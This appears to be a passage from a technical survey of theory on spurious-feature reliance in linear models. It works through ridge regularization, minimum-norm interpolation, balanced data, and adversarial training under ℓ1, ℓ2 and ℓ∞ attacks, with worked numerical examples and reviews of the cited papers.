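At τ = 0.5, the excess loss is 0.094 under training conditions and 0.464 when the correlation reverses. A model with the same penalty using only the core feature would have a weight of 0.67 and an excess loss of 0.111 in both cases. Adding the spurious feature therefore lowers the loss by less than 0.02 while the correlation holds, but raises it by 0.35 if the correlation reverses.

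As the penalty increases, the spurious covariance C first rises and then falls. It peaks at τ = √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 here. The peak value is (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/2, which stays below one half even for nearly identical features. At high penalties, C falls only because the penalty shrinks every output towards zero, while the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising towards ρ.

### The effective penalty

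With limited data, the penalty λ that the user sets has a stronger effect than it would with unlimited data. Bombari and Mondelli's Theorem 1 makes this precise for the case where n and d are both large and of similar size. With high probability, C is then close to the value that unlimited data would give with a larger penalty τ, which is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr(Σ(Σ + τI)⁻¹).

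The trace on the right is the sum of μ/(μ + τ) over the eigenvalues μ of Σ. Directions with variance far above τ each add almost one to this sum, and those with variance far below τ add almost zero. The sum is thus an effective number of features, p, and the equation becomes τ = λ/(1 − p/n). With many examples per effective feature, τ is barely larger than λ, and it grows as the number of examples falls.

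The formula for C itself is

C ≈ θ*ᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ*,

where P keeps the spurious coordinates of a vector and sets the others to zero. The vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ* holds the weights that unlimited data would give with penalty τ, and PΣθ* holds the covariances between the spurious features and the label. The formula multiplies each spurious weight by the matching covariance and adds up the results, which in the two-coordinate version comes to ρw_s. The probability that the true C differs from this value by more than t is at most Kd·exp(−dt⁴/K) for some constant K. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, but Bombari and Mondelli show that it also works for some other distributions without heavy tails.

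For example, suppose the data consist of many independent pairs of one core and one spurious coordinate, each with ρ = 0.8, and only one core coordinate affects the label. With 2.5 examples per feature, a penalty of λ = 0.39 acts like τ = 0.5. The table above then applies to the pair containing that core coordinate, except that limited data add random error to the loss.

### What determines the amount of reliance

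To interpret their formula, Bombari and Mondelli derive three upper bounds on the size of C. C can never exceed the smallest of them.

One bound, C, is the largest covariance between a linear combination of core features and a linear combination of spurious features, where each combination's weight vector has length one. If core and spurious features are uncorrelated, C is zero.

Another bound on C is the squared largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by τ. It forces C towards zero under heavy penalties because, as explained above, they shrink the outputs. This shrinkage also raises the ordinary test loss.

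The remaining bound is the most informative. It is proportional to τ, so it forces C to zero as the penalty vanishes, provided there are more examples than features. It also depends on how closely the core features determine the spurious ones. The relevant quantity is the Schur complement,

S = Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs,

where Σ_ss, Σ_cc and the other two blocks hold the covariances within and between the two sets of features. For Gaussian data, S is the covariance matrix of the spurious features once the core features are known, and in the two-coordinate version it is just 1 − ρ². The smaller its smallest eigenvalue, the more closely some spurious direction follows the core features, and the weaker the bound becomes. The bound also rises with the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ss, which Bombari and Mondelli use as a measure of how easy the spurious features are to learn.

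Their example of an easy feature is a background whose pixels behave consistently across images, so that most of its variance lies in a few directions. A ridge penalty increases with the size of the weights, and a feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to change the output. In the two-coordinate version with ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, quadrupling the variance of X_s raises C from 0.20 to 0.31, and cutting it to a quarter lowers C to 0.08. The correlation and the information in the feature are the same in all three cases. Without a penalty, rescaling X_s would not change C.

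The bounds are accurate only at the extremes. In the same example with both variances equal to 1, the three bounds are 0.8, 6.5 and 0.89, while C is 0.20. But the last bound is almost exact for very small τ.

An upper bound can rise without C rising, so Bombari and Mondelli also measured C in simulations. They used 400 core features, 400 spurious features and, by default, 2,000 examples, and averaged over ten runs. At λ = 1, C rose with the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ss and fell as the smallest eigenvalue of S increased, as expected. The ordinary test loss moved in the opposite direction in both cases. When core and spurious features were drawn independently of each other at test time, the loss followed the same trend as C.

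The simulation of easy features changes both ease and correlation, because Bombari and Mondelli kept S fixed while they changed the largest eigenvalue. With their default settings, raising that eigenvalue from 1 to 2 also raises the correlation in the relevant direction from 0.71 to 0.87. Part of the simulated increase in C must therefore come from the stronger correlation. The conclusion still holds, since the rescaling example above gives a higher C with the correlation fixed.

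### Why the best penalty for test loss involves reliance

People usually choose λ by minimizing the loss on held-out data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this tends to select a penalty at which C is positive and still rising.

Raising λ slightly from 0 reduces the random error in the weights by an amount proportional to τ. The systematic error from shrinking the weights grows only with τ², so the test loss falls at first, while C rises in proportion to τ. At larger penalties, the error from shrinkage dominates and the test loss rises again. In the Gaussian simulations, the test loss was still falling and C still rising at λ near 0.1, and C peaked at a λ of about 1.

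The proof that the test loss reaches its minimum before C peaks requires core features that are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1, and enough examples per feature. For the independent pairs with ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the proof needs about 550 examples per feature, but the conclusion can hold with far fewer. With 2.5 examples per feature, Bombari and Mondelli's formula for the test loss has its minimum at τ ≈ 0.5, just before C peaks at τ ≈ 0.6. This penalty lowers the excess test loss from 0.67 to 0.27 and raises C from 0 to 0.20. With noisier labels, the minimum can come after the peak. When σ² = 4, it moves to τ ≈ 1.8, where C is past its peak but still 0.16.

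Bombari and Mondelli conclude that spurious correlations can help on test data from the training distribution. However, removing the penalty would not necessarily make the model safer under a shift. If the correlation reverses in every pair in the example with σ² = 1, the same approximation gives an excess loss of about 0.67 with the best penalty and 3.04 with none. The unpenalized model has a C of zero, but its spurious weights are so noisy that the reversal hurts it much more. C measures only systematic reliance on the spurious features, and random reliance can matter more when there are few examples per feature.

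### When a penalty lowers reliance

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a ridge penalty can reduce reliance on spurious features even with unlimited data. They study spurious patterns that appear in very few training examples. For example, they cite a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave other images with pink backgrounds a higher probability of showing him.

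Their linear analysis uses label-generated features. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the core features are the label's signal plus noise of variance σ_c². The spurious features are normally just noise of variance σ_s², but in a share γ of the positive examples they also contain a fixed pattern. If the core signal and the pattern both have size 1, the weights satisfy

w_s/w_c = (γ/2)(σ_c² + λ)/(σ_s² + γ(1 − γ)/2 + λ).

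Suppose the pattern appears in 1% of positive examples, or one example in 200 overall, with σ_c² = 1 and σ_s² = 0.01. Without a penalty, the core weight is 0.50 and the spurious weight is 0.17. The spurious weight is large for such a rare pattern because the spurious feature varies so little in the other examples. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the core weight falls only slightly, to 0.48, but the spurious weight falls to 0.02.

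The basic model gives a formula of the same form. If the core feature has measurement noise of variance ν, the two-coordinate weights satisfy

w_s/w_c = ρ(ν + τ)/(1 − ρ² + τ).

In both formulas, the penalty adds the same amount to the core feature's noise (the numerator) and the spurious feature's unexplained variance (the denominator). This increases the smaller quantity by a larger proportion, so the penalty raises relative reliance when the core noise is smaller and lowers it when the core noise is larger. Bombari and Mondelli's core features have no noise, so in the two-coordinate version the ratio starts at zero and can only rise. In the rare-pattern example, the core noise is 1 and the within-class variance of the spurious feature is about 0.015, so the ratio falls.

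The disagreement therefore depends on how noisy the core features are, and little on how rare the pattern is. At ρ = 0.8, the dividing line is ν = 0.36. With ν = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 raises the ratio from 0.22 to 0.56, and with ν = 2, the same penalty lowers it from 4.4 to 2.3. Predicting the effect of a penalty on a real dataset would require knowing how completely the available inputs capture the core features. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their linear analysis extends to neural networks, but they found that a suitable penalty also reduced, without eliminating, networks' reliance on rare patterns.

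### Fewer examples than features

If there are fewer examples than features, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. A common choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. One reason to study such solutions, given in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026), is that gradient-based training often converges to them from a suitable starting point. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights converges to the minimum-norm solution, which is also the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero.

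This preference for small weights acts as an implicit penalty. In Bombari and Mondelli's equation for τ, the effective number of features cannot exceed n. With 2d features and n < 2d, τ must therefore stay positive even as λ goes to zero. For the independent pairs with ρ = 0.8, the limiting value of C is about 0.14 when n/(2d) = 0.75, 0.20 when n/(2d) = 0.5, and 0.14 when n/(2d) = 0.25. The value at 0.5 is the highest that any ridge penalty could produce. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result for a class of nonlinear models, which behave as if they had a penalty even when λ = 0.

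Khani and Liang study the minimum-norm solution without noise, so that they can see exactly how the spurious feature affects the solution. The input has d core features x and one spurious feature s, and there are fewer than d training examples. The target is Y = ⟨θ*, x⟩ and the spurious feature is s = ⟨β*, x⟩, where both vectors now cover only the core features.

When a model is trained on only the core features, its minimum-norm weights are Πθ*, where Π is the projection onto the directions that the training inputs span. The model learns the part of θ* in those directions and sets the rest to zero.

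The full model can also put a weight w on s. To keep fitting the data, its core weights must then be Π(θ* − wβ*), so the sum of squares is

‖Πθ* − wΠβ*‖² + w².

The minimum is at

ŵ = θ*ᵀΠβ*/(1 + β*ᵀΠβ*).

The numerator measures how similar the target and the spurious feature are along the directions seen in training. Unless it is zero, the model uses the spurious feature, even though the core features alone could fit the training data perfectly.

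The smallest case has two core features, θ* = [2, 2], β* = [1, α] and a single training example, x = [1, 0], for which s = 1 and Y = 2. The core-only model learns the weights [2, 0]. The full model learns [1, 0] and puts a weight of 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Because s equals x₁ + αx₂, the full model's predictions are 2x₁ + αx₂. Its effective weight on the second core feature is therefore α, while the core-only model's is zero. The training data contain no information about this weight. Its correct value is 2, so the full model is more accurate if and only if α is between 0 and 4.

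More data do not always remove the reliance on the spurious feature. If the training inputs span every direction, Π becomes the identity matrix, and both models predict perfectly as long as s = ⟨β*, x⟩. But ŵ is still nonzero unless θ* and β* are orthogonal. The basic model behaves differently because it assumes an invertible Σ, so no spurious feature is an exact linear function of the core ones. Here s is such a function, so no amount of data from the training distribution is enough to determine that its weight should be zero.

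### When removing the spurious feature raises the error

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 gives the condition under which the full model beats the core-only model on a given test distribution or group, assuming that the relationship between the spurious feature s and the core features still holds. Let u and v be the parts of the target and the spurious feature, respectively, that come from directions unseen in training. The core-only model misses u, so its squared error is E[u²]. The full model in effect predicts u by ŵv, so its squared error is E[(u − ŵv)²]. The full model is better exactly when ŵ lies strictly between zero and 2E[uv]/E[v²]. The relationship between the spurious feature and the target must therefore have the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, and ŵ must be less than twice the error-minimizing weight in magnitude.

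The training data determine ŵ but contain no information about u and v. Whether the spurious feature helps depends on whether a resemblance in the seen directions also holds in the unseen ones.

Removing the spurious feature can increase error in some groups and reduce it in others. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, θ* = [2, 2, 2] and β* = [1, 2, −2], and the only training example is x = [1, 0, 0]. The core-only model learns [2, 0, 0]. The full model puts a weight of 1 on the spurious feature s and predicts as if its weights were [2, 2, −2]. Its weight for the second feature is correct, but its weight for the third is further from the true value of 2 than the core-only model's weight of 0. If the unseen features are uncorrelated, the full model has lower error than the core-only model in groups where the second feature has more than three times the variance of the third, and higher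 error where it has less than three times. The full model is guaranteed to do no worse on such data only if β* is a multiple of θ*.

All this assumes that s keeps its relationship with the core features. Khani and Liang also consider the worst case, in which s can take any value in its possible range for each test input. The core-only model then always has the lower error, because changing s does not affect its predictions.

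### Why balanced data are not enough

A common remedy for a spurious correlation is to balance the training data so that the spurious feature carries no information about the label. For example, non-toxic comments can be added to a dataset until each identity term is as common in them as in toxic comments. Khani and Liang show that when there are fewer training examples than features, balancing does not guarantee that the model ignores the spurious feature, or that the feature's effect on the error is harmless.

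In their example, θ* = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β* = [1, 1, −1, −1]. The two training inputs are [1, 0, 0, 0], with target 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with target 0. The spurious feature equals 1 in both, so it doesn't help predict the target, but the full model still gives it a weight of 1/3. The test inputs are [0, 2, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0, 1], with the same spurious values and targets as the training inputs. The core-only model predicts 0 for both, for an average squared error of 0.5, while the full model predicts −1/3 for both, for an average of 0.94.

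To see why balance fails, one can write the spurious weight in terms of the training data. If the rows of Z are now the core features alone, and the vectors s and Y list the spurious values and targets of the training examples, then

ŵ = sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y/(1 + sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹s).

Balancing the data controls the relationship between s and Y, but the weight also depends on the matrix (ZZᵀ)⁻¹, which comes from the core features and changes how much each pair of examples counts. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of spurious values and targets, balanced or not, one can choose core features that make the full model better on one test set and worse on another. Both test sets have the same spurious values and targets as the training set. They prove a similar result for when the target and the spurious feature depend on entirely different core features. The effect of deleting the spurious feature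 therefore depends on the distribution of the core features as well as on how the spurious feature relates to the target.

This result shows that balance does not rule out the failure. The proof uses core features chosen to produce the failure and does not establish how often real data look like that.

### Several spurious features

Deleting one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another. Let θ* = [2, 2, 2], with two spurious features given by the vectors [1, −3, 0] and [1, 0, −3]. The only training input is [1, 0, 0], so the first core feature and both spurious features equal 1, and the target is 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives each of these three features a weight of 2/3. After one spurious feature is deleted, the weights on the other two must still sum to 2, so each becomes 1.

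The model has become more sensitive to the remaining spurious feature. Its implied weight on the second core feature moves from −2 to −3, although the correct value is 2, so errors are larger for groups that vary mainly in that feature. The implied weight on the third core feature improves from −2 to 0. The total weight on spurious features falls from 4/3 to 1, so the deletion reduces overall reliance on them but concentrates it on fewer inputs. In general, the weight on the remaining spurious feature increases when the spurious features resemble each other along the directions seen in training. If they are unrelated there, deleting one leaves the weight on the other unchanged.

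### A remedy that uses unlabelled data

The full model is sometimes more accurate, but it makes errors when s changes. Khani and Liang keep its predictions but remove the dependence on s with a method called robust self-training. The method needs more than d additional examples that include the core and spurious features but not the target. The full model first predicts a target for each of these examples. A second model, which uses only the core features, is then trained on the original examples and the newly labeled ones.

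In the linear setting, the second model learns the weights

Πθ* + ŵ(I − Π)β*.

The second model fills in the unseen directions with the full model's estimate, expressed through the core features. In the example with θ* = [2, 2], it learns [2, α] and puts no weight on s. Its predictions match the full model's as long as s = ⟨β*, x⟩, and they don't change if s changes. Khani and Liang also tried the method on neural networks, where the second model's average accuracy came close to the full model's.

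Self-training also transfers the full model's mistakes. In the three-feature example, the second model learns [2, 2, −2], which still gives the third feature the wrong weight. Self-training therefore protects against changes in s but not against a misleading guess about the unseen directions. It also depends on unlabelled examples in which s still has its original relationship with the core features. If that relationship has already shifted in those examples, the full model's predictions for them will be wrong, and the second model will learn those errors.

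## Theory of adversarial training in the linear model

Adversarial training can make a model rely on a spurious feature even with unlimited data and no explicit penalty on the weights. It changes each training input by the perturbation δ, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most, and trains the model on the changed inputs. It is meant to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give wrong answers. Moayeri and colleagues derived the effect on the basic model and found that it depends on how the perturbation's size is measured.

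### Attack norms and dual norms

Three norms are common measures of the size of a perturbation. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. With two coordinates and ε = 1, an ℓ1 attacker can change one coordinate by 1 or both by 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker can change both by about 0.71, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change both by 1.

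A perturbation δ changes the output of a linear model with weights θ by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause is called the dual norm of θ. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.3:

- An ℓ1 attacker does best by spending everything on the first coordinate, which changes the output by 0.6, the larger weight.
- An ℓ2 attacker divides the budget in proportion to the weights, for a change of √(0.6² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.67.
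- An ℓ∞ attacker moves both coordinates fully, for a change of 0.9, the sum of the weights.

The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are therefore dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

### The loss under attack

Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the model's error on an unchanged input. The attack turns it into r − ⟨δ, θ⟩. The absolute value of this is at most |r| + |⟨δ, θ⟩|, and the second term is at most ε‖θ‖_q. The attacker can reach both limits at once by choosing the most damaging direction and then the sign that adds to the existing error. The worst squared error is therefore

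(|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².

Its expected value is

E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q E|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q².

In the basic model, r is Gaussian with mean zero and variance

σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*) + σ²,

and the expected absolute value of such a variable is c₁σ_θ, where c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Substituting this, setting c₂ = 1 − c₁² and completing the square gives Moayeri and colleagues' Theorem 1:

L(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)².

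The theorem also shows that L is convex. Both σ_θ and ‖θ‖_q are convex in θ, and the square of a nonnegative convex function is convex. Any local minimum found by a numerical search is therefore global.

The derivation follows an earlier one for ℓ2 attacks by Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They proved that when features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best weights are the true weights multiplied by a single factor below 1. A feature with a true weight of zero therefore keeps a weight of zero, so the attack makes the model rely on spurious features only if they are correlated with core features.

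The loss L depends on the weights only through σ_θ and ‖θ‖_q, and it rises with both. The best weights therefore have the smallest error variance among weights with the same dual norm. The attack size and the label noise determine only how far the weights shrink, while the norm determines which weights shrink first.

### What each attack does in two dimensions

Without an attack, the best weights in the two-coordinate version are (1, 0). Any attack on data with noisy labels pushes the core weight w_c below 1, which leaves an error of (1 − w_c)X_c + W. The spurious feature correlates with this error, so the model could reduce the error by giving that feature a nonzero weight. Whether it does depends on how much that weight adds to the dual norm.

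Under ℓ1 attacks, the dual norm is the larger of the two weights. A spurious weight smaller than the core weight adds nothing to the penalty, so the optimal w_s is the value that minimizes the error variance, ρ(1 − w_c). As ε grows, w_c falls and w_s rises until both equal ρ/(1 + ρ), and then they shrink together. With ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the weights meet at 0.44 when ε is about 0.23.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, so a unit of weight incurs the same penalty on either coordinate. Training therefore puts weight where it reduces the error most. Suppose the spurious coordinate is kX_s, where k is its scale relative to the core coordinate. Its covariance with the remaining error is kρ(1 − w_c), compared with 1 − w_c for the core coordinate. As long as w_c is between 0 and 1, the spurious coordinate gets weight only if kρ exceeds 1, which never happens at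 equal scales (k = 1).

Moayeri and colleagues state the condition as spurious features having a larger scale than core ones. The two-dimensional formula is stricter and requires k to exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 at ρ = 0.8. With k = 3 and σ² = 1, for example, the core weight reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.5, and the model then uses only the spurious feature until its weight also reaches zero at ε ≈ 2.1.

ℓ2 attacks are the intermediate case. For a given ℓ2 norm, the weights with the smallest error variance are exactly those that a ridge penalty produces, so adversarial training follows the same path as ridge regression. The spurious weight is positive for every attack strong enough to matter and too weak to remove all the weights, with no threshold on scale. Unlike under ℓ1 attacks, the two weights never become equal.

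The table compares the attacks at ε = 0.33, ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 1. The losses are for unperturbed inputs and leave out σ².

| Attack | w_c | w_s | Loss at ρ = 0.8 | Loss at ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓ1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| ℓ2 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.70 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ℓ∞, with X_s multiplied by 3 | 0.39 | 0.13 (equivalent to 0.39 before scaling) | 0.14 | 0.90 |

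The ℓ2 row matches the ridge solution for a penalty of τ = 0.5. With equal scales, the ℓ∞ attack is the strongest of the three, since it allows every perturbation that the other norms allow. Yet it causes no reliance on spurious features, so an attack's strength does not by itself predict how much a model will rely on them.

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model used only core features, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker could concentrate on those and leave the spurious ones intact, so the model would benefit from using the spurious ones too. The same holds with the roles reversed. In equilibrium, the model uses both and the attacker has to split the perturbation budget between them. An ℓ∞ attacker can perturb every coordinate by up to ε at once, so adding a spurious feature does not help the model resist the attack unless the feature is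 too large for a perturbation of that size to disrupt.

### Simulations with five features

To test whether reliance rises with ε in a larger model, Moayeri and colleagues minimized L numerically with two core and three spurious features, all built from five independent Gaussian sources. One core feature is the first source plus half the second, and the other is half the first plus the second. Each spurious feature is the sum of a different one of the remaining three sources and η times each of the first two. They then rescaled all features to variance 1 and used label noise with standard deviation 0.1. The correlation between each spurious feature and each core feature is 0.32 at η = 0.25 and 0.55 at η = 0.5.

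Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the spurious features' share of the squared weights rose with ε. Under ℓ1 attacks it levelled off at (m − c)/m, where m is the number of features and c the number of core ones, so with five features, two of them core, the plateau is at 60%. Simulations with 4 or 10 core features and varying numbers of spurious ones fit the same formula. The share levels off there because the ℓ1 attack penalizes only the largest weight, which pushes all the weights towards the same value.

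Unlike this plateau, the corresponding limit for ℓ2 attacks depends on the strength of the correlation. As ε approaches the value where all weights become zero, the formula gives weights proportional to each feature's covariance with the label. In the five-feature design, the spurious share approaches 16% at η = 0.25, 36% at η = 0.5 and 53% at η = 1. At larger ε, every weight is zero and the share is undefined.

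Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not rely on the spurious features when they had the same scale as the core features. When Moayeri and colleagues multiplied the spurious features by a scaling factor, reliance on them rose with both the factor and ε. Reliance was measured as the spurious features' share of squared weight. Enlarging a feature normally lowers this share, so the measure probably understates the effect.

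The last simulation, at η = 0.25, created a distribution shift by adding random noise with standard deviation σ_Q to the mixing proportions of the spurious features. For ℓ∞ attacks, the spurious features had three times their usual scale, just above the threshold of 2.85 that the formula implies for this design. Without the shift, the model trained on all features sometimes had a lower loss and sometimes a higher loss than the model trained on core features alone. With the shift, the model trained on all features was consistently more vulnerable.

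That result is more a consequence of the reliance on spurious features than a separate test of it. Averaged over the noise, the shift adds 5σ_Q² times the sum of squared spurious weights to the ordinary loss. It therefore raises the loss of any model with nonzero spurious weights, however the model was trained, and leaves the core-only model's loss unchanged. The noise also increases the variance of the spurious features, so the test does not isolate the effect of a broken correlation.

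The theorem proves only the form of the loss and its convexity. The two-dimensional results above follow directly from it, but the general claim that reliance rises with ε is based on the simulations. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two further limits: core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, and the analysis covers only the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data.

### Adversarial training with limited data

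The first step of the derivation needs no assumption about the distribution, so it also applies to a finite training set. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) use this step to compare adversarial training with older methods. They find that ℓ2 training resembles ridge regression, while ℓ∞ training resembles the lasso, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the ℓ∞ and lasso solutions were almost indistinguishable as the attack size and the penalty varied.

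Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when there are fewer examples than features, adversarial training with any attack below a certain size leads to the same solution, the one with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the training data exactly. For ℓ2 attacks, this is the minimum-norm solution that Khani and Liang studied, so their results about spurious features apply unchanged.

In Khani and Liang's smallest example, which has one training example, the minimum-norm solution puts a weight of 1 on both the first core feature and the spurious feature. By Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold, ℓ2 adversarial training gives these weights for any ε below √2 ≈ 1.41 and sets every weight to zero above it. Without the spurious feature, the threshold is 1. The spurious feature lets the model keep fitting the data under a stronger attack because the attacker has to split the perturbation between two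 features.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear classifiers when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. It divides the features into blocks that differ in how well they predict the label and how easily an attack can disrupt them. Adversarial training can defend some directions without lowering accuracy, but defending others trades accuracy for robustness. Each block affects the label and the blocks are uncorrelated with each other, so the model has no spurious features in the sense used here. Extending the theory to correlated core and spurious blocks would make it more relevant to shortcut learning.

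### When adversarial training lowers reliance

Moayeri and colleagues note that ℓ∞ training sometimes seemed to reduce networks' reliance on backgrounds. Their theory can explain why a model would ignore a spurious feature after ℓ∞ training, but not why it would use the feature less than after ordinary training. In the basic model, ordinary training already gives the spurious feature no weight, so ℓ∞ training cannot reduce reliance on it.

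Adversarial training can reduce relative reliance on the spurious feature if the core feature is noisy. With noise of variance 0.5 on the core feature and ρ = 0.8, ordinary least squares gives the spurious feature slightly more weight than the core one. The formula for L still holds, with σ_θ² as the variance of the new error. As ℓ∞ attacks grow stronger, both weights shrink, but the spurious weight reaches zero while the core weight is still 0.29. The core weight stays above zero longer because the core feature's covariance with the label is 1, compared with 0.8 for the spurious feature. Even ℓ2 attacks reduce the ratio of spurious to core weight here, from 1.11 towards 0.8, as a ridge penalty would.

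Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found related exceptions in classification. In their model, one Gaussian feature always points to the correct label, apart from noise, and another does so only in most examples. A feature's separability is the distance between its two clusters relative to the noise. They fit a linear classifier, use it to perturb the training data once, fit a second classifier to the perturbed data, and test both classifiers on data without the spurious correlation.

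If the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced test data. But ℓ∞ perturbations can raise accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when the correlation is strong but the core feature is more separable. Simulations with standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations at every step, showed the same patterns. Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data, partly because separability is hard to measure in real images. At least for ℓ∞ attacks, their results narrow Moayeri and colleagues' conclusion to cases where the spurious feature has some advantage over the core feature.

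Restricting the attacker can also change the effect. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) use a single perturbation for all the examples from one environment. They argue that this perturbation should target whatever the images share, such as a grassy background, and show that the resulting penalty is closely related to the IRMv1 penalty. In their test on images with random backgrounds, accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training (72.6% compared with 71.9%).

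The linear model does not predict even that gain. With zero-mean data, a shared perturbation is as likely to reduce an individual error as to increase it, so it adds only ε²‖θ‖_q² to the expected loss. For ℓ2 perturbations, this is a ridge penalty with τ = ε². At ε = 0.33 the penalty is 0.11, while a separate attack on each example corresponds to a penalty of 0.5. The shared perturbation therefore creates less reliance, but still some. Xin and colleagues' argument applies only when spurious features have a common nonzero value within each environment, which the basic model excludes.

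### Spurious features and non-robust features

The finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features seems to conflict with a well-known account of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are vulnerable because they use "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still correlates after the worst allowed perturbation. On this account, adversarial training works by stopping the model from using features that are useful but not robust.

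To test whether such features predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues assigned random new labels to images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network would give it the new label. Nearly all the images looked mislabelled to a person, but a network trained on them classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. When the old label determined the new one, so that the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary images.

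Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give a simple model of the same idea in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label is 1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of d other features is the label times a small number η, plus noise of variance 1. Each of these alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 when d = 10,000.

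An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature so that it points to the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when p = 95%, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unperturbed data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Robustness in this model therefore comes from dropping the weak features. Moayeri and colleagues describe their results as in tension with such claims, and also report that adding a spurious colour cue to CIFAR-10 images improved accuracy under attack.

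The two accounts are compatible, because "spurious" concerns changes in the data distribution and "non-robust" concerns small perturbations of single inputs. For example, a background that fills half the image may be spurious but hard to disguise with a small perturbation, while a faint texture may be easy to reverse yet predict the label wherever the images come from. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the features they study may differ from those that cause adversarial vulnerability.

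In both linear examples, the formula for L under strong ℓ∞ attacks favours the inputs with the largest covariance with the label. In Tsipras and colleagues' data, this covariance is 0.9 for the strong feature and η for each weak one, so the formula would favour the strong feature. In the two-coordinate version, it is 1 for the core feature and kρ for the spurious one, so the formula favours the spurious feature if kρ is above 1. Neither comparison depends on which correlation will hold after a shift. Adversarial training therefore removes spurious features that are small in scale and can increase reliance on large ones.

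Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model has a similar implication for ℓ2 attacks. In this model, the label generates the features. Robust training learns the correct class means but overestimates the noise, by the largest factor in the directions where the noise is smallest. The classifier therefore gives relatively less weight to low-variance features. A low-variance spurious feature would lose influence, while a high-variance one would gain influence relative to a low-variance core feature.

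Later work has complicated the account of non-robust features without overturning it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features are also useful for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. They trained networks on Tiny-ImageNet images that contained only non-robust features. With supervised learning, these networks reached 0.65 times the accuracy of networks trained on the full images. The ratio was only 0.07 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. They conclude that non-robust features are themselves a kind of shortcut, useful only for the type of training that produced them. If so, some features could be both spurious and non-robust, and adversarial training would reduce reliance on them.

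Non-robust features also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that there could be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. But when researchers build non-robust features into the data, adversarial training seems to target them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies a toy network that has to represent many features, 70 of them non-robust by design. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 however sparse the data were, including in two settings where ordinary training kept every feature.

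## Theory of linear classifiers and small groups

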